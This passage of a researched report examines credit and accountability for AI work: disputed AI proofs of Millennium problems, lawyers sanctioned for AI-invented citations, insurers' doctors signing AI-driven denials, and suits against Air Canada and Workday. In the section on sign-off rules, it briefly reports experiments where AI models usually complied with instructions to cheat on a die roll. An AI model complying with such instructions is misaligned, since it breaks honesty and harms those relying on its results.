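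The drafts might also have played no role. Buckmaster suspects that OpenAI concentrated on the force after hearing about his method. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, says the two approaches look different now that he can compare them. The choice of the force isn't strong evidence of a leak, because the force is part of the official problem and the Madrid papers were public. A large team of agents trying every route could have settled on the force without Buckmaster's help.

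OpenAI admits that it acted on the rumour. Even without details, such a rumour is valuable, because a company is more willing to spend several million dollars on a problem if it thinks someone has just shown that it can be solved. Mathematicians have no clear customary way to credit this. They cite papers and sometimes thank colleagues for conversations, but they don't normally thank a rival for making them think a problem was worth attempting.

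The contribution of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa is much clearer. Both AI-assisted teams relied heavily on their work, according to Quanta Magazine. Buckmaster thinks Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Martínez-Zoroa said he was happy for Buckmaster, though "it would have been nice to do this ourselves."

### An outside committee on Yang–Mills

OpenAI handled its next big results differently. On October 26 it announced results including a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, exists as a well-defined mathematical object. DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026) reports that the company gave each of its three main discoveries a team of outside experts to verify the proof, explain it in readable form, check which earlier work it used and decide how to release it.

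A committee of five physicists and mathematicians, led by the Nobel laureate David Gross, agreed to check the Yang–Mills proof. *« Aucune raison scientifique de retarder » la preuve* (Lausson, 2026) reports that AGMAI, a group of nine mathematicians, objected that only the committee had access to the proof and asked OpenAI to publish it immediately. The committee refused to release the 1,147 pages before checking them, and put the first part online on November 10.

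In their fourth statement, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported two problems that a proof checker couldn't have caught. The theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was slightly too weak to establish that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. The second problem they found was that the earlier work on which the construction rests "is not properly credited".

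The committee didn't name that work or say how much of the proof depended on it, so the people whose work OpenAI used can't show the finding to a hiring committee, and other readers can't use it to correct their own citations. OpenAI doesn't seem to have responded publicly.

The experience convinced the committee that a short, fixed delay before publication is worthwhile. They compare it to the one at arXiv, where moderators hold papers for a few days. But they also think the group that applies a policy shouldn't also set it, so on November 25 they released everything else they had, marked as unassessed, and called for an open discussion among physicists.

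Such a delay would do more to get people credited if it also applied to the announcement. OpenAI got its headlines on October 26, and the committee reported the missing credit a month later, when fewer people were paying attention. Holding back the proof during that month did not reduce OpenAI's publicity, but it kept the proof from other mathematicians who might have recognised their own work in it.

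### Sources that leave no trace

A similar complaint concerned Anthropic. In October, the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted the number theorist Álvaro Lozano-Robledo on elliptic curves (solution sets of certain cubic equations) that Claude had found. Lozano-Robledo said that the curves exploited work by Noam Elkies, some of it with Zev Klagsbrun, and that someone had to "reverse engineer the examples found by Claude" for people to learn this.

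This short quotation from a video doesn't establish how much of the examples came from that earlier work. Anthropic doesn't seem to have replied publicly. But if Lozano-Robledo is right, an expert had to work backwards from the answer to find earlier work that a human author would probably have acknowledged in a footnote.

Anthropic did name its sources in another project. Its agents spent eleven days in August writing a Lean version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and the only mathematics people wrote was the one-line statement of the goal. Anthropic's report credits Mathlib, the main library of Lean proofs, as well as a project at Imperial College London and another called flt-regular.

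It was easier to identify whose code a proof used than whose ideas it used. A Lean proof has to import every library it uses, so the code lists them all. The logs record the use of an idea only if an agent looks up a paper while working. OpenAI's agents produced about 130 billion tokens (short pieces of text) on Navier–Stokes. At a normal reading speed, one person would need more than 3,000 working years to read them, so in practice only another AI system could search the logs. If the model learned the idea during training, there may be no record of its source.

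### The Clay Institute's prize rules

The Millennium Prizes have a written credit rule, unlike most of mathematics. According to the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules*, a solution must meet four conditions before the institute can award a prize:

- A suitable outlet, normally a refereed journal with a worldwide reputation, has published it.
- At least two years have passed since then.
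- Mathematicians around the world generally accept it.
- It answers the questions in the official description of the problem.

The institute can then give the prize to one person, divide it among several or award nothing. It promises to "pay special attention" to whether the solution depends crucially on insights that someone published earlier. If so, it may mention those insights in the prize citation or recommend including their author in the award. This matters to people who invent methods, because credit based on priority alone tends to overlook them. Grigori Perelman, the only winner so far, turned down the money in 2010, partly because he thought Richard Hamilton, whose approach he had completed, deserved just as much credit.

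OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof meets the last condition. The official description allows a smooth force, although many experts think of the problem without one and may feel that OpenAI found a loophole. For some other Millennium problems, the institute can award a small prize for a counterexample of that kind and keep the main prize for a reformulated question. That provision doesn't apply to Navier–Stokes, where the institute evaluates both proofs and counterexamples in the standard way.

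The other conditions will take years to meet. If a journal published the proof in September 2027, the institute couldn't consider a prize before September 2029. Nobody can claim a Millennium Prize, because the institute accepts no submissions and decides for itself which solutions to consider. The prize is also a million dollars, which is less than OpenAI spent on computing. OpenAI's statement that it doesn't intend to claim the money therefore may not show doubt about whether its proof meets the criteria, though The Next Web read it that way.

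Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa have the best case for a share, because they published their method years earlier and both teams used it. The rule allows an award to include someone for prior work, so it isn't clear whether the two could receive a prize on their own if no person counts as the solver. The institute interprets its own rules and could probably allow it. Buckmaster and Alpöge have a weaker claim, since they posted their papers two days after OpenAI's agents had finished.

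The institute may also award no prize if it can't decide who deserves the credit. A dispute over who did what could therefore cost the Madrid pair a share of $1 million, while OpenAI, which doesn't want the money, would lose very little.

The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, raises the same questions. On November 20 Alpöge announced an AI proof of it that a computer had formally verified. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated December 4, the Clay Mathematics Institute calls this a moment of "enormous historic significance" but expects a long struggle before people understand the proof. It acknowledges that it wrote its rules when computer verification was far less developed, but it stands by the slow pace of evaluation and by the rules' principles, which concern broad acceptance based on understanding as well as correctness.

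That seems right for credit, even if it looks slow for a proof already known to be correct. A Lean file can't show which earlier papers supplied the key ideas, and people may need two years to find them. But if three number theorists spend those two years turning the proof of the Riemann hypothesis into a book that others can follow, the institute can count their book as evidence that mathematicians accept the proof, while its rules don't provide for giving them a share of the prize. The institute may also struggle to identify a person who solved the problem if AI found the decisive ideas, as with the paper that Anthropic signed as Claude.

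### Who gains from speed and secrecy

The institute's slow process has little effect on AI laboratories, which get most of their reward on the day they announce a result. Suppose a laboratory values being first at 100 points and being second at nothing. Tracing the sources of its proof would take three weeks, and the laboratory thinks there is a 20% chance that a rival will announce the same result in that time, so by waiting it would lose 20 points on average. If it announces immediately, there is a 50% chance that someone will later find a missing source. If the embarrassment is as bad as losing 10 points, the laboratory would lose 5 on average. It would do better to wait only if the embarrassment were as bad as losing more than 40 points.

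A better solution might be to reduce what a laboratory loses by waiting. Mathematicians could agree that priority depends on when someone deposits a proof with an independent body, and that nobody announces the result until outside experts have looked for its sources. A laboratory that deposited first would keep its priority during the three weeks, so even mild embarrassment would give it a reason to look for missing citations. The body would have to keep the proof secret, and a rival who ignored the agreement could still get the press coverage.

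On September 11, three days after OpenAI's announcement, 25 Fields medallists, including Terence Tao and Maryna Viazovska, signed a declaration warning that competition among AI companies could damage mathematics. Voss (2026), in *AI Ethics Row Over OpenAI's Navier-Stokes Proof*, reports that they criticised the companies for putting speed ahead of verification, attribution and passing on understanding.

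The race had already led Buckmaster and Alpöge to publish their papers earlier than planned, after they learned that OpenAI knew of their progress. Buckmaster apologised that one of the three papers "can only be described as AI slop". Publishing early secured them priority for the Euler result but left other mathematicians with a paper that was harder to read.

OpenAI also changed its approach. In September it announced the Navier–Stokes result on a press call, but by October it had put outside teams in charge of checking earlier work and looking for missing sources. Nobody has shown that the criticism caused this change, and the Yang–Mills paper still left out credit that the committee thought it should have given.

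Mathematicians now have a reason to keep unpublished ideas out of commercial AI tools, but the tools are probably too useful for many of them to give up. Suppose a researcher thinks she has a 10% chance of solving a problem alone and a 40% chance with AI. Using AI improves her chance of getting credit unless she thinks that, if she finds a proof, she is more than 75% likely to lose credit for it because of a leak. She could lower that risk by using a business account or running an open model on her own computer.

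OpenAI says the September leak came through gossip, not Codex. A researcher who believes that might keep using the tools but stop talking to colleagues. This would be worse for mathematics than a boycott of Codex, because ideas spread through seminars and conversations long before anyone publishes them. There is no good evidence yet that mathematicians have become more secretive, though Juhász was already hesitant to discuss his ideas because a listener might use them.

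### Guo's proposal: subtract what AI can do

Shortly before the Navier–Stokes dispute, Qi Guo, a mathematician at Renmin University of China, proposed a different way to assign credit (*Evaluating mathematical merit*, 2026). Guo would give no credit for any part of a paper that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if a person did it by hand. The author would get credit for the rest, such as choosing the problem, making the decisive observation, creating a concept or taking responsibility for the mathematics.

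He would also ask authors to disclose what they used AI for, such as searching the literature or repairing a proof. Reviewers would judge every paper against the same baseline, so they wouldn't try to detect hidden AI use from the writing style.

This would remove most of authors' incentive to hide their use of a model, because a routine calculation would earn no credit whether a person or a model did it. Nobody would then have to catch or punish liars.

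The rule would also give most of the credit for Navier–Stokes to the right people. Standard tools couldn't have produced Martínez-Zoroa's method in 2021, so he and Córdoba would keep full credit for it. Buckmaster and Alpöge would get credit for seeing its potential and steering the models, but less for the proof the models wrote. OpenAI's staff would get some credit for choosing the problem, though they chose it after hearing a rumour.

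However, the date of the comparison matters a great deal. A current model can explain the Madrid method because it may have trained on the papers that introduced it. If reviewers compared those papers with today's tools, they would deny the papers credit for ideas the tools learned from them. Reviewers would need models from before each paper appeared, which may no longer be available. Even then, two equally good papers could get different amounts of credit because one appeared a month after a new model.

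Reviewers would also have to decide what counts as a standard tool. OpenAI's proof came from an unreleased model and several million dollars' worth of computing, which no ordinary author could have used. If such systems count, a student at a small university could lose credit for a lemma that only a few companies could have reproduced. If they don't, the companies' staff could get credit for work that their private models did. A yearly list of public models and a spending limit would make the rule easier to apply, but a journal would still have to run the comparison for each paper, and AI tools don't give the same answer every time.

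### Juhász on competition and attribution

Juhász worries less about who finds a proof. He thinks the purpose of mathematics is to increase public knowledge, and that anyone who wants to reserve certain problems for humans should explain how the public benefits. He compares people who want this to cancer researchers who would turn down a quick cure from AI because they value running experiments.

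He doesn't excuse OpenAI's alleged failures to credit people or keep what they said in confidence, but he treats competition as a separate matter. Some mathematicians were upset that OpenAI joined the race at all after hearing a rumour, and he points out that scooping has always been more common than they like to admit. Sometimes it is accidental, as when someone forgets a conversation and later "independently" rediscovers the idea. He compares this to a model trained on the conversation, but notes that OpenAI denies this happened with Navier–Stokes.

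The two problems need different solutions. Mathematicians could ask a company to cite Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, and not to train on customers' drafts, without asking it not to work on a famous problem. A ban on competing would be hard to defend if competition gets the public the proof sooner.

Competition is old, but it can still do harm. A human rival who heard in 2016 that someone was close to solving Navier–Stokes would have needed months or years to catch up, and Buckmaster could have finished his papers in that time. OpenAI needed 88 hours. Sharing early ideas is much riskier when a rival can catch up that quickly after hearing a rumour, and Juhász's own goal of increasing public knowledge depends on people being willing to share them.

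## Lawyers and insurance doctors who sign for AI work

A lawyer has to approve a court filing and answer for it, however much of it came from AI. In California, a licensed person has to do the same when a health insurer rejects a treatment as medically unnecessary. Neither the lawyer nor the insurer can name an AI instead, though Anthropic could put its model's name on a mathematics paper. These rules stop anyone from formally blaming the AI, but they don't guarantee that the person who signs has checked anything.

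### What a lawyer's signature certifies

Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer to sign every written filing in a federal civil case (people without a lawyer sign their own). By signing, the lawyer certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry and believe that existing law supports the arguments, or that there is a serious argument for changing it. This applies whether a person or an AI wrote the document.

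Delaware's Court of Chancery has a very similar rule. One of its judges, Lori Will (2026), wrote in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* that lawyers can't meet this duty by relying on a paralegal, "much less on an artificial intelligence program".

The first well-known case was *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023. Two New York lawyers filed a brief citing decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and stood by them after the other side said it couldn't find them. The court imposed a $5,000 penalty. It held that a fake opinion is not "existing law", so nobody who checks properly can certify one.

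### Counting the cases that courts noticed

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about material invented by AI, mostly false citations. It had 2,334 cases by late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Many involve people without a lawyer. In October, Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 American cases, of which 587 involved lawyers. Those rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

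The growth may have stopped, but the newest figures tend to be too low because Charlotin keeps finding older decisions. Robert reports 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second and 376 for the third, and Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better AI tools. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gave a total of about 712 at the end of December 2025. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) later found 2,203 cases in the database, 1,264 from 2026 and 939 from earlier years. Charlotin must therefore have added more than 200 older cases during 2026, and similar additions could erase the third-quarter decline.

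Better tools may not explain the decline either. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested eight generations of ChatGPT models on the same 92 legal drafting tasks. The share of invented or mismatched citations fell from around 25% with GPT-3.5 to 1.23% with a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1. The study didn't test any models from 2026, which may well do better.

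The database can't show how often AI-assisted filings contain false citations, because nobody knows how many such filings there are or how many false citations went unnoticed. Running an AI detector over court records wouldn't give a reliable count of AI-assisted filings. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* cites a study in which paraphrasing AI text cut detection accuracy from 70.3% to 4.6%. Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered.

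### What a false citation costs a lawyer

Penalties vary widely. In August 2026 Choe-Groves (2026), a federal judge hearing a case in Delaware, gave a lawyer only a warning because the lawyer understood how serious his mistake was. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit (2026) complained in February that the problem "shows no sign of abating". In the same case it fined a lawyer $2,500 for false citations followed by evasive answers, as Coale (2026) reports in *Fifth Circuit Sanctions Opinion Gives Practical Advice for AI Use*. The largest American penalty in Vaquill's count is $110,204, from *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* in Oregon. The court also dismissed the clients' claims, according to *Use of AI hallucinated cases results in 100K in penalties*.

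Vaquill found a sum of money in 158 of the 587 American lawyer cases. The median sum was $3,000, which works out at about $800 per case across all 587 cases. The real average is at least that high, because 69 of the sums were $5,000 or more, and it could be much higher. Some of the money covers the other side's legal fees.

Suppose a lawyer files an AI draft with 20 citations and checks none of them. If errors are independent, the chance that at least one citation is false is about 22% at GPT-4o's error rate and 74% at GPT-5.1's. If one in ten filings with a false citation leads to a court decision (a guess, since nobody knows the real rate), the expected fine is between $18 and $59. Checking 20 citations might take three hours, so the fines alone are far too small to justify the time.

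Other losses matter more. About one in five of the lawyers' cases included a professional sanction. If a sanction cost a lawyer $50,000 in lost work, the average cost of getting caught would rise to nearly $11,000, and the expected loss from filing GPT-5.1's draft unchecked would be about $800. That is close to the price of three hours' work, so many lawyers would check it. But if a better model invented only one citation in a thousand, the expected loss would drop to about $21, and a lawyer who thought only about money would stop checking. The few remaining errors would then be more likely to reach the court.

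A lawyer who bills by the hour can charge the client for time spent checking AI work, while one who works for a flat fee or a share of the winnings gets no extra pay for it.

Once someone finds an error, lawyers usually do better by admitting it. Feldman (2026), in *After the Hallucination*, reviewed 100 recent American cases and found that serious consequences were much less common for lawyers who promptly admitted the problem and more common for those who misled the court or blamed someone else. Lawyers who made smaller mistakes may also find it easier to admit them, so honesty may not explain the whole difference. But blaming a machine doesn't help much. One lawyer in Charlotin's database said viruses and malware on his computer were to blame and still had to pay $1,500.

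### Five signatures and no check

In *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas found that five lawyers on the same side had broken Rule 11. One of them, Sandeep Seth, had used AI to research and draft a brief and hadn't verified its citations. A decision he cited twice, *Hockett v. City of Topeka*, didn't exist, and its case number belonged to a Social Security appeal that the same judge had handled. The lead lawyer never looked at the brief before it was filed. The local lawyer in Kansas received it on the day it was due and read all of it but relied on the others for the citations. The opposing side found the errors.

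Each lawyer could assume that another had checked, which is the problem Holmström described in teams. The court held everyone who signed to the full duty. It then released one lawyer from further sanctions and penalised the other four in proportion to the part each had played.

Other judges have been easier on local lawyers. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found three lawyers at fault but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The judge spared the local lawyer, who had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility anyway. That seems fair, but if courts did this regularly, local lawyers would have a reason to prefer getting briefs late.

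Rule 11 also makes a law firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations unless there are exceptional circumstances. In the Delaware case, Will ordered the lawyer who signed, Richard Rollo, and his firm to explain why she shouldn't sanction them. His brief contained made-up quotations, and his correction removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Rollo chaired the firm's AI subcommittee and had left the citations to a junior lawyer and a paralegal.

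In November the court ordered Rollo to pay $2,500 personally but spared the firm, which had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees, according to Brinsa. In another case, an appeals judge wrote that supervisors may be accountable "if training and oversight have been neglected", ComplexDiscovery reports. If a policy and some training are enough to protect a firm, it has a good reason to provide both but less reason to give its lawyers the time to follow them. Large firms already have such policies. In April 2026, Sullivan & Cromwell told a New York bankruptcy court about its "comprehensive policies and training requirements" in a letter. *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two Way Street* (Barago, 2026) uses the letter to show why lawyers should check their opponents' filings.

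### What opponents can and can't find

Lawyers' signatures are much more reliable because opponents want to win and can look up every citation. In the Delaware case, the opponents pointed out the errors five days after Rollo filed the brief. A court can also make the lawyer at fault pay for this checking. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations. Without such an order, a lawyer who skips the check saves time by shifting the work to the opponent, the judge and the judge's clerks.

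Invented cases are the easiest errors to find. In *A Ceaseless Struggle*, Calvert (2026) warns that AI tools also produce false claims and quotations that are hard to find. Software can help, but it isn't good enough to replace a careful reader. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from legal briefs and had GPT-5 look for them using search tools. It found 84% of the errors, but judging by its overall score, only about four in ten of its warnings were right. It did worst on wrong page numbers, finding 53% of them.

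It is even harder to show that the person who signed gave the case no thought. Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Filings Show Lawyers Must Do More Than Check Citations* describes filings that lawyers signed but that didn't reflect any lawyer's analysis or understanding of the case. Every citation in such a filing could be real. A client might lose because the AI conceded a point that a good lawyer would have contested, and the opponent would have no reason to complain.

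New rules mostly concern citations. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a Florida rule that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate. California's state bar has proposed a similar duty, and Texas has proposed that signing a filing should certify that its citations, quotations and holdings aren't fabricated, according to *Commit or Abstain?*. These rules clarify what counts as a reasonable inquiry, but they add little to a duty that courts already enforce. They could make filings worse if lawyers spend their limited time on citations and none on the argument.

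### Denials in 1.2 seconds

American health insurers employ doctors to decide whether treatments are medically necessary. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A simple algorithm compared each patient's diagnosis with the tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for it, then put the mismatches into batches for a doctor to sign.

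At 1.2 seconds each, the doctors spent about 100 hours on all 300,000 denials. Five minutes on each would have taken 25,000 hours. Cigna disputed the report. It said the system sped up payment for routine procedures and didn't prevent anyone from getting care, because it reviewed claims after treatment. Patients could still be billed, however. If the report is accurate, Cigna was paying its doctors for their signatures, since nobody can give useful medical advice that quickly.

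### The lawsuit over nH Predict

In 2023, the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth over its use of nH Predict, a model that estimates how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital. Both patients had Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans within the federal insurance programme for older people. The families claim that UnitedHealth used the model to deny care in violation of its insurance agreements, according to the summary in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2026), an order of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota.

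The health news site STAT reported, in an investigation described in InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, that managers had set clinical employees a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the model's projection. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the goal applied to the average across patients, an employee who let one patient stay longer would have to send another home early. UnitedHealth denies that the model makes coverage decisions. A spokesperson quoted in Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* called the model a guide and said the decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan.

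No court has decided who is right. On March 9, 2026, a judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over at least some documents in six of the seven categories the plaintiffs had requested, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. The documents include records on whether the company designed the tool to override doctors' judgment, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. In May the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota reset the deadlines for gathering evidence and for deciding whether the case can cover other patients. In August the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence, as the plaintiffs' response in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2026) shows.

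### How to tell whether a doctor decided

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, covers insurers that use AI or other software to review whether care is medically necessary. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues, may deny, delay or change care on those grounds. That person must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. The software can't rely only on data about groups of patients, and regulators may inspect it. The law probably wouldn't help the patients in the UnitedHealth case, because federal law overrides most state rules on Medicare Advantage.

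A doctor who signed a batch of denials without opening the files would break this law. But the insurer's records would show a licensed doctor's name on every denial, as the law requires, so a regulator would need other evidence of whether the doctor opened the files.

The first evidence to check for whether a doctor reviewed a patient's file is the computer log, which can show whether the doctor opened it and for how long. An average of 1.2 seconds per file is hard to reconcile with a real review, but four minutes is much weaker evidence that one took place, since a doctor can leave a file open while doing something else. Written reasons used to be good evidence of review too, but a model can now produce a convincing paragraph about any patient in seconds.

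A regulator could also count how often doctors disagree with the software. If a model is wrong about 5% of patients and doctors overrule it for 0.1%, they are missing nearly all of its mistakes. The regulator would need a separate estimate of how often the model is wrong, which it could get by, for instance, having other doctors review a random sample of cases without seeing the model's answers. Otherwise an insurer could satisfy the regulator by telling its doctors to overrule an arbitrary 5% of cases.

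The most direct test would be to slip in some files where the software's answer is clearly wrong and see how many the doctor catches. Doctors who sign everything would fail within a day. Ye proposes identifying the decisions for which a person must be able to explain the reasoning, respond to a challenge and correct any mistake. A regulator could apply this by picking a few of last week's denials and asking the doctor to explain each one with the patient's file at hand. SB 1120 requires a qualified person to make the decision but doesn't require either test.

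### Time, information, power to refuse and a chance of getting caught

A person who signs for AI work will check it properly only if they have enough time, the right information, the power to refuse and a real chance of being caught if they don't. The table compares a lawyer with the insurance staff in the two cases, taking the allegations as true.

| | Lawyer with an AI-drafted brief | Doctor signing batches at Cigna | Staff using nH Predict |
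|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Usually hours, but sometimes only the last day | 1.2 seconds per claim | Unknown |
| Information | Court decisions, though the best databases cost money | Patient's file, apparently unopened | Patient's records and the model's projection |
| Power to refuse | Strong, because the brief needs a signature | Exists on paper, but not at that speed | Limited by the 1% goal |
| Chance of getting caught | High for an invented case if the opponent checks | Low | Low |

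The biggest difference is in the last row. Patients who are denied coverage seldom learn how the insurer decided, and may be too ill to appeal. The families suing UnitedHealth alleged that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, and that more than 90% of those who do succeed. On those figures, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and about 18 reversals. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so we can't assume that 90% of the other denials were wrong too. But if even 5% of them were, about 500 patients would have lost care they were entitled to.

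Finding out what happened also takes much longer in the UnitedHealth case. Rollo's opponents needed five days and a legal database. The families had been suing UnitedHealth for more than two years when the judge ordered it to produce records about the design of its model.

Lawyers can also check AI work much faster than they could do it themselves. Looking up a citation takes minutes and writing a brief takes days, so a lawyer who checks every citation still saves a lot of time by using AI. A doctor checking whether a patient can safely go home after 14 days has to do most of the assessment again. Matthias's objection to human checkers, that nobody would need the machine if an expert reviewed every decision, therefore applies more strongly to insurers. An insurer that paid for a proper review of every denial would save little by using the model, so complying with SB 1120 would mean giving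 up most of the money the model could otherwise save.

### Protecting patients and clients, or supplying someone to blame

The best argument for sign-off rules is that they keep someone in the process who can refuse and has something to lose. In the die-roll experiments, many human agents refused to cheat when told to, while the AI models usually complied. A doctor who thinks a denial is dangerous can also refuse, and under SB 1120 the insurer can't then let the software deny care without a doctor. Courts have consistently held lawyers responsible, even those who blamed paralegals, family emergencies or the AI itself.

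Critics of sign-off rules can argue that the signature may protect the organisation more than the patient or client. An insurer can answer any complaint by saying that a doctor decided, even if the doctor had no time to read the file. The doctor then becomes a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a system someone else designed. In law, the burden falls mainly on people with little help. Stanford CIS looked at 114 American cases up to October 2025 and found that 90% of the law firms involved were solo practices or small firms. Large firms may catch more errors before filing, but they can also better afford the databases and staff to do it.

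Which of these is right depends on who controls the conditions for checking. Solo lawyers decide how many cases to take and when to start on a brief, so a threat to their licence can lead directly to more careful work. But an insurance doctor's pace is set by the insurer. Punishing the doctor for signing too fast does little good if the insurer can hire another one and keep the same targets.

A better penalty would fall on the insurer. If a regulator found from the logs that doctors had spent seconds on each claim, it could treat the whole batch as unsigned and make the insurer review every claim again. Reviewing Cigna's 300,000 denials for five minutes each at $150 an hour would cost $3.75 million, plus whatever Cigna then had to pay patients. The insurer would have much less to gain from rushing its doctors, even if none of them lost a licence. The insurer could still tell doctors to wait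 four minutes before clicking, so the regulator would also need to plant test cases.

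## Company liability: blaming the AI in court

When an insurer in California denies care as medically unnecessary, a licensed person must make the decision, but most companies don't need anyone to take personal responsibility for what their AI does. When a chatbot misleads a customer or a program rejects a job applicant, the person harmed usually has to sue a company. The company may argue that the AI acted on its own, that another firm made the software, or that nobody could have predicted the result. Courts and lawmakers have shown little sympathy for the first defense, but the other two can still succeed.

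### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt used Air Canada's website to book a flight after his grandmother's death. The site's chatbot told him that he could buy an ordinary ticket and apply for the cheaper bereavement fare afterwards. It also linked to a page where the airline said it didn't give this discount after travel. Air Canada refused his application, and he claimed C$880, the difference between the two fares, according to Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada’s ‘remarkable’ denial of liability*.

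The case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Business Law Today reports that Air Canada had already admitted that the chatbot used "misleading words". But the airline pointed out that the correct information was elsewhere on its site, and argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot.

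The tribunal took Air Canada's argument to mean that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, and called the argument remarkable. The phrase is the tribunal's reading of an argument that the airline never explained, although many accounts say that Air Canada made this claim itself.

In February 2024 the tribunal found Air Canada liable to Moffatt for negligent misrepresentation. The law firm Lerners breaks this finding down into five elements: Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, its chatbot gave him false information, the airline was negligent in doing so, he relied on the information, and he lost money as a result. The airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and a customer had no reason to know that one part of the site was accurate and another wasn't. Moffatt got $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and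 fees.

The legal scholar Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, calls the decision low-level and its analysis rather superficial. The decision doesn't bind other courts. The result still seems right, because otherwise an airline could owe its customers less for the same bad advice by replacing its call-centre staff with a chatbot.

Blaming the AI fails in court, but an award of this size still gives an airline little reason to test its chatbot, because few people sue over a few hundred dollars. If the same wrong answer costs 1,000 customers $650 each and ten of them sue, the airline pays about $8,000, and the other 990 customers together lose about $644,000.

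### Software that rejects job applicants

Air Canada was the only company Moffatt could blame. But when one company makes the software and another uses it, each can say the other made the decision.

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through software made by Workday and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In 2023 he sued Workday in a federal court in California, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

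An employer in this position could say none of its staff saw the application. Workday says it doesn't hire anyone and that its customers set the criteria and make the decisions. Federal job discrimination laws cover employers, employment agencies and unions, and a software vendor isn't obviously any of these.

In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin held that Workday wasn't an employment agency, because it didn't find workers for its customers. But the same laws define an employer to include its agents. Lin held that Workday was an agent if Mobley's account was true, because employers had then handed it part of their traditional role of rejecting some applicants and moving others forward. It made no difference that Workday did the screening with software instead of people. Lin contrasted this with a spreadsheet, which an employer can use to sort applicants without the spreadsheet's maker taking part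 in the decision.

Lin dismissed the claim that Workday discriminated on purpose, but let Mobley proceed with claims of disparate impact. In such a claim, the plaintiff must show that a practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage, but not that anyone behind the software intended to discriminate.

In May 2025 Lin allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, open to applicants aged 40 and over whom Workday's tools had screened out since September 2020. Workday had told the court that its customers rejected about 1.1 billion applications through its software in that period. The ruling decided only that the applicants could sue together. Workday denies that its tools discriminate, and there doesn't seem to have been a verdict on that yet.

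The agency theory could change how vendors design and sell their products. A vendor sounds less like an agent if it advertises software that "suggests a ranking" than if it advertises software that rejects unsuitable applicants. To avoid looking like an agent, a vendor could add a button for a recruiter to press before each rejection. Applicants are no better off if the recruiter presses it 500 times a day, much like the doctors who signed denials in batches.

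### Who pays and who tests

Suppose 50 employers use the same screening software. A flaw in the model makes it reject older applicants, at an expected loss of $40,000 per employer, or $2 million in total. The vendor could find and fix the flaw for $500,000. A single employer would need a $60,000 outside audit to find it. Each employer also chooses its own settings, such as a filter for recent graduates. These settings add $20,000 of expected loss per employer, which a $5,000 review would prevent.

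| Who pays for the losses | Does the vendor test the model? | Do employers review their settings? | Spent on tests and reviews | Loss that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employers only | No | Yes | $250,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Vendor only | Yes | No | $500,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Both, half each | Yes | Yes | $750,000 | $0 |

If only employers pay for the losses, none of them will spend $60,000 on an audit to avoid a $40,000 loss, and the vendor loses nothing. If only the vendor pays, it tests the model, but employers have no reason to spend even $5,000 on their settings. If they share the losses equally, the vendor saves $1 million by spending $500,000, and each employer saves $10,000 by spending $5,000.

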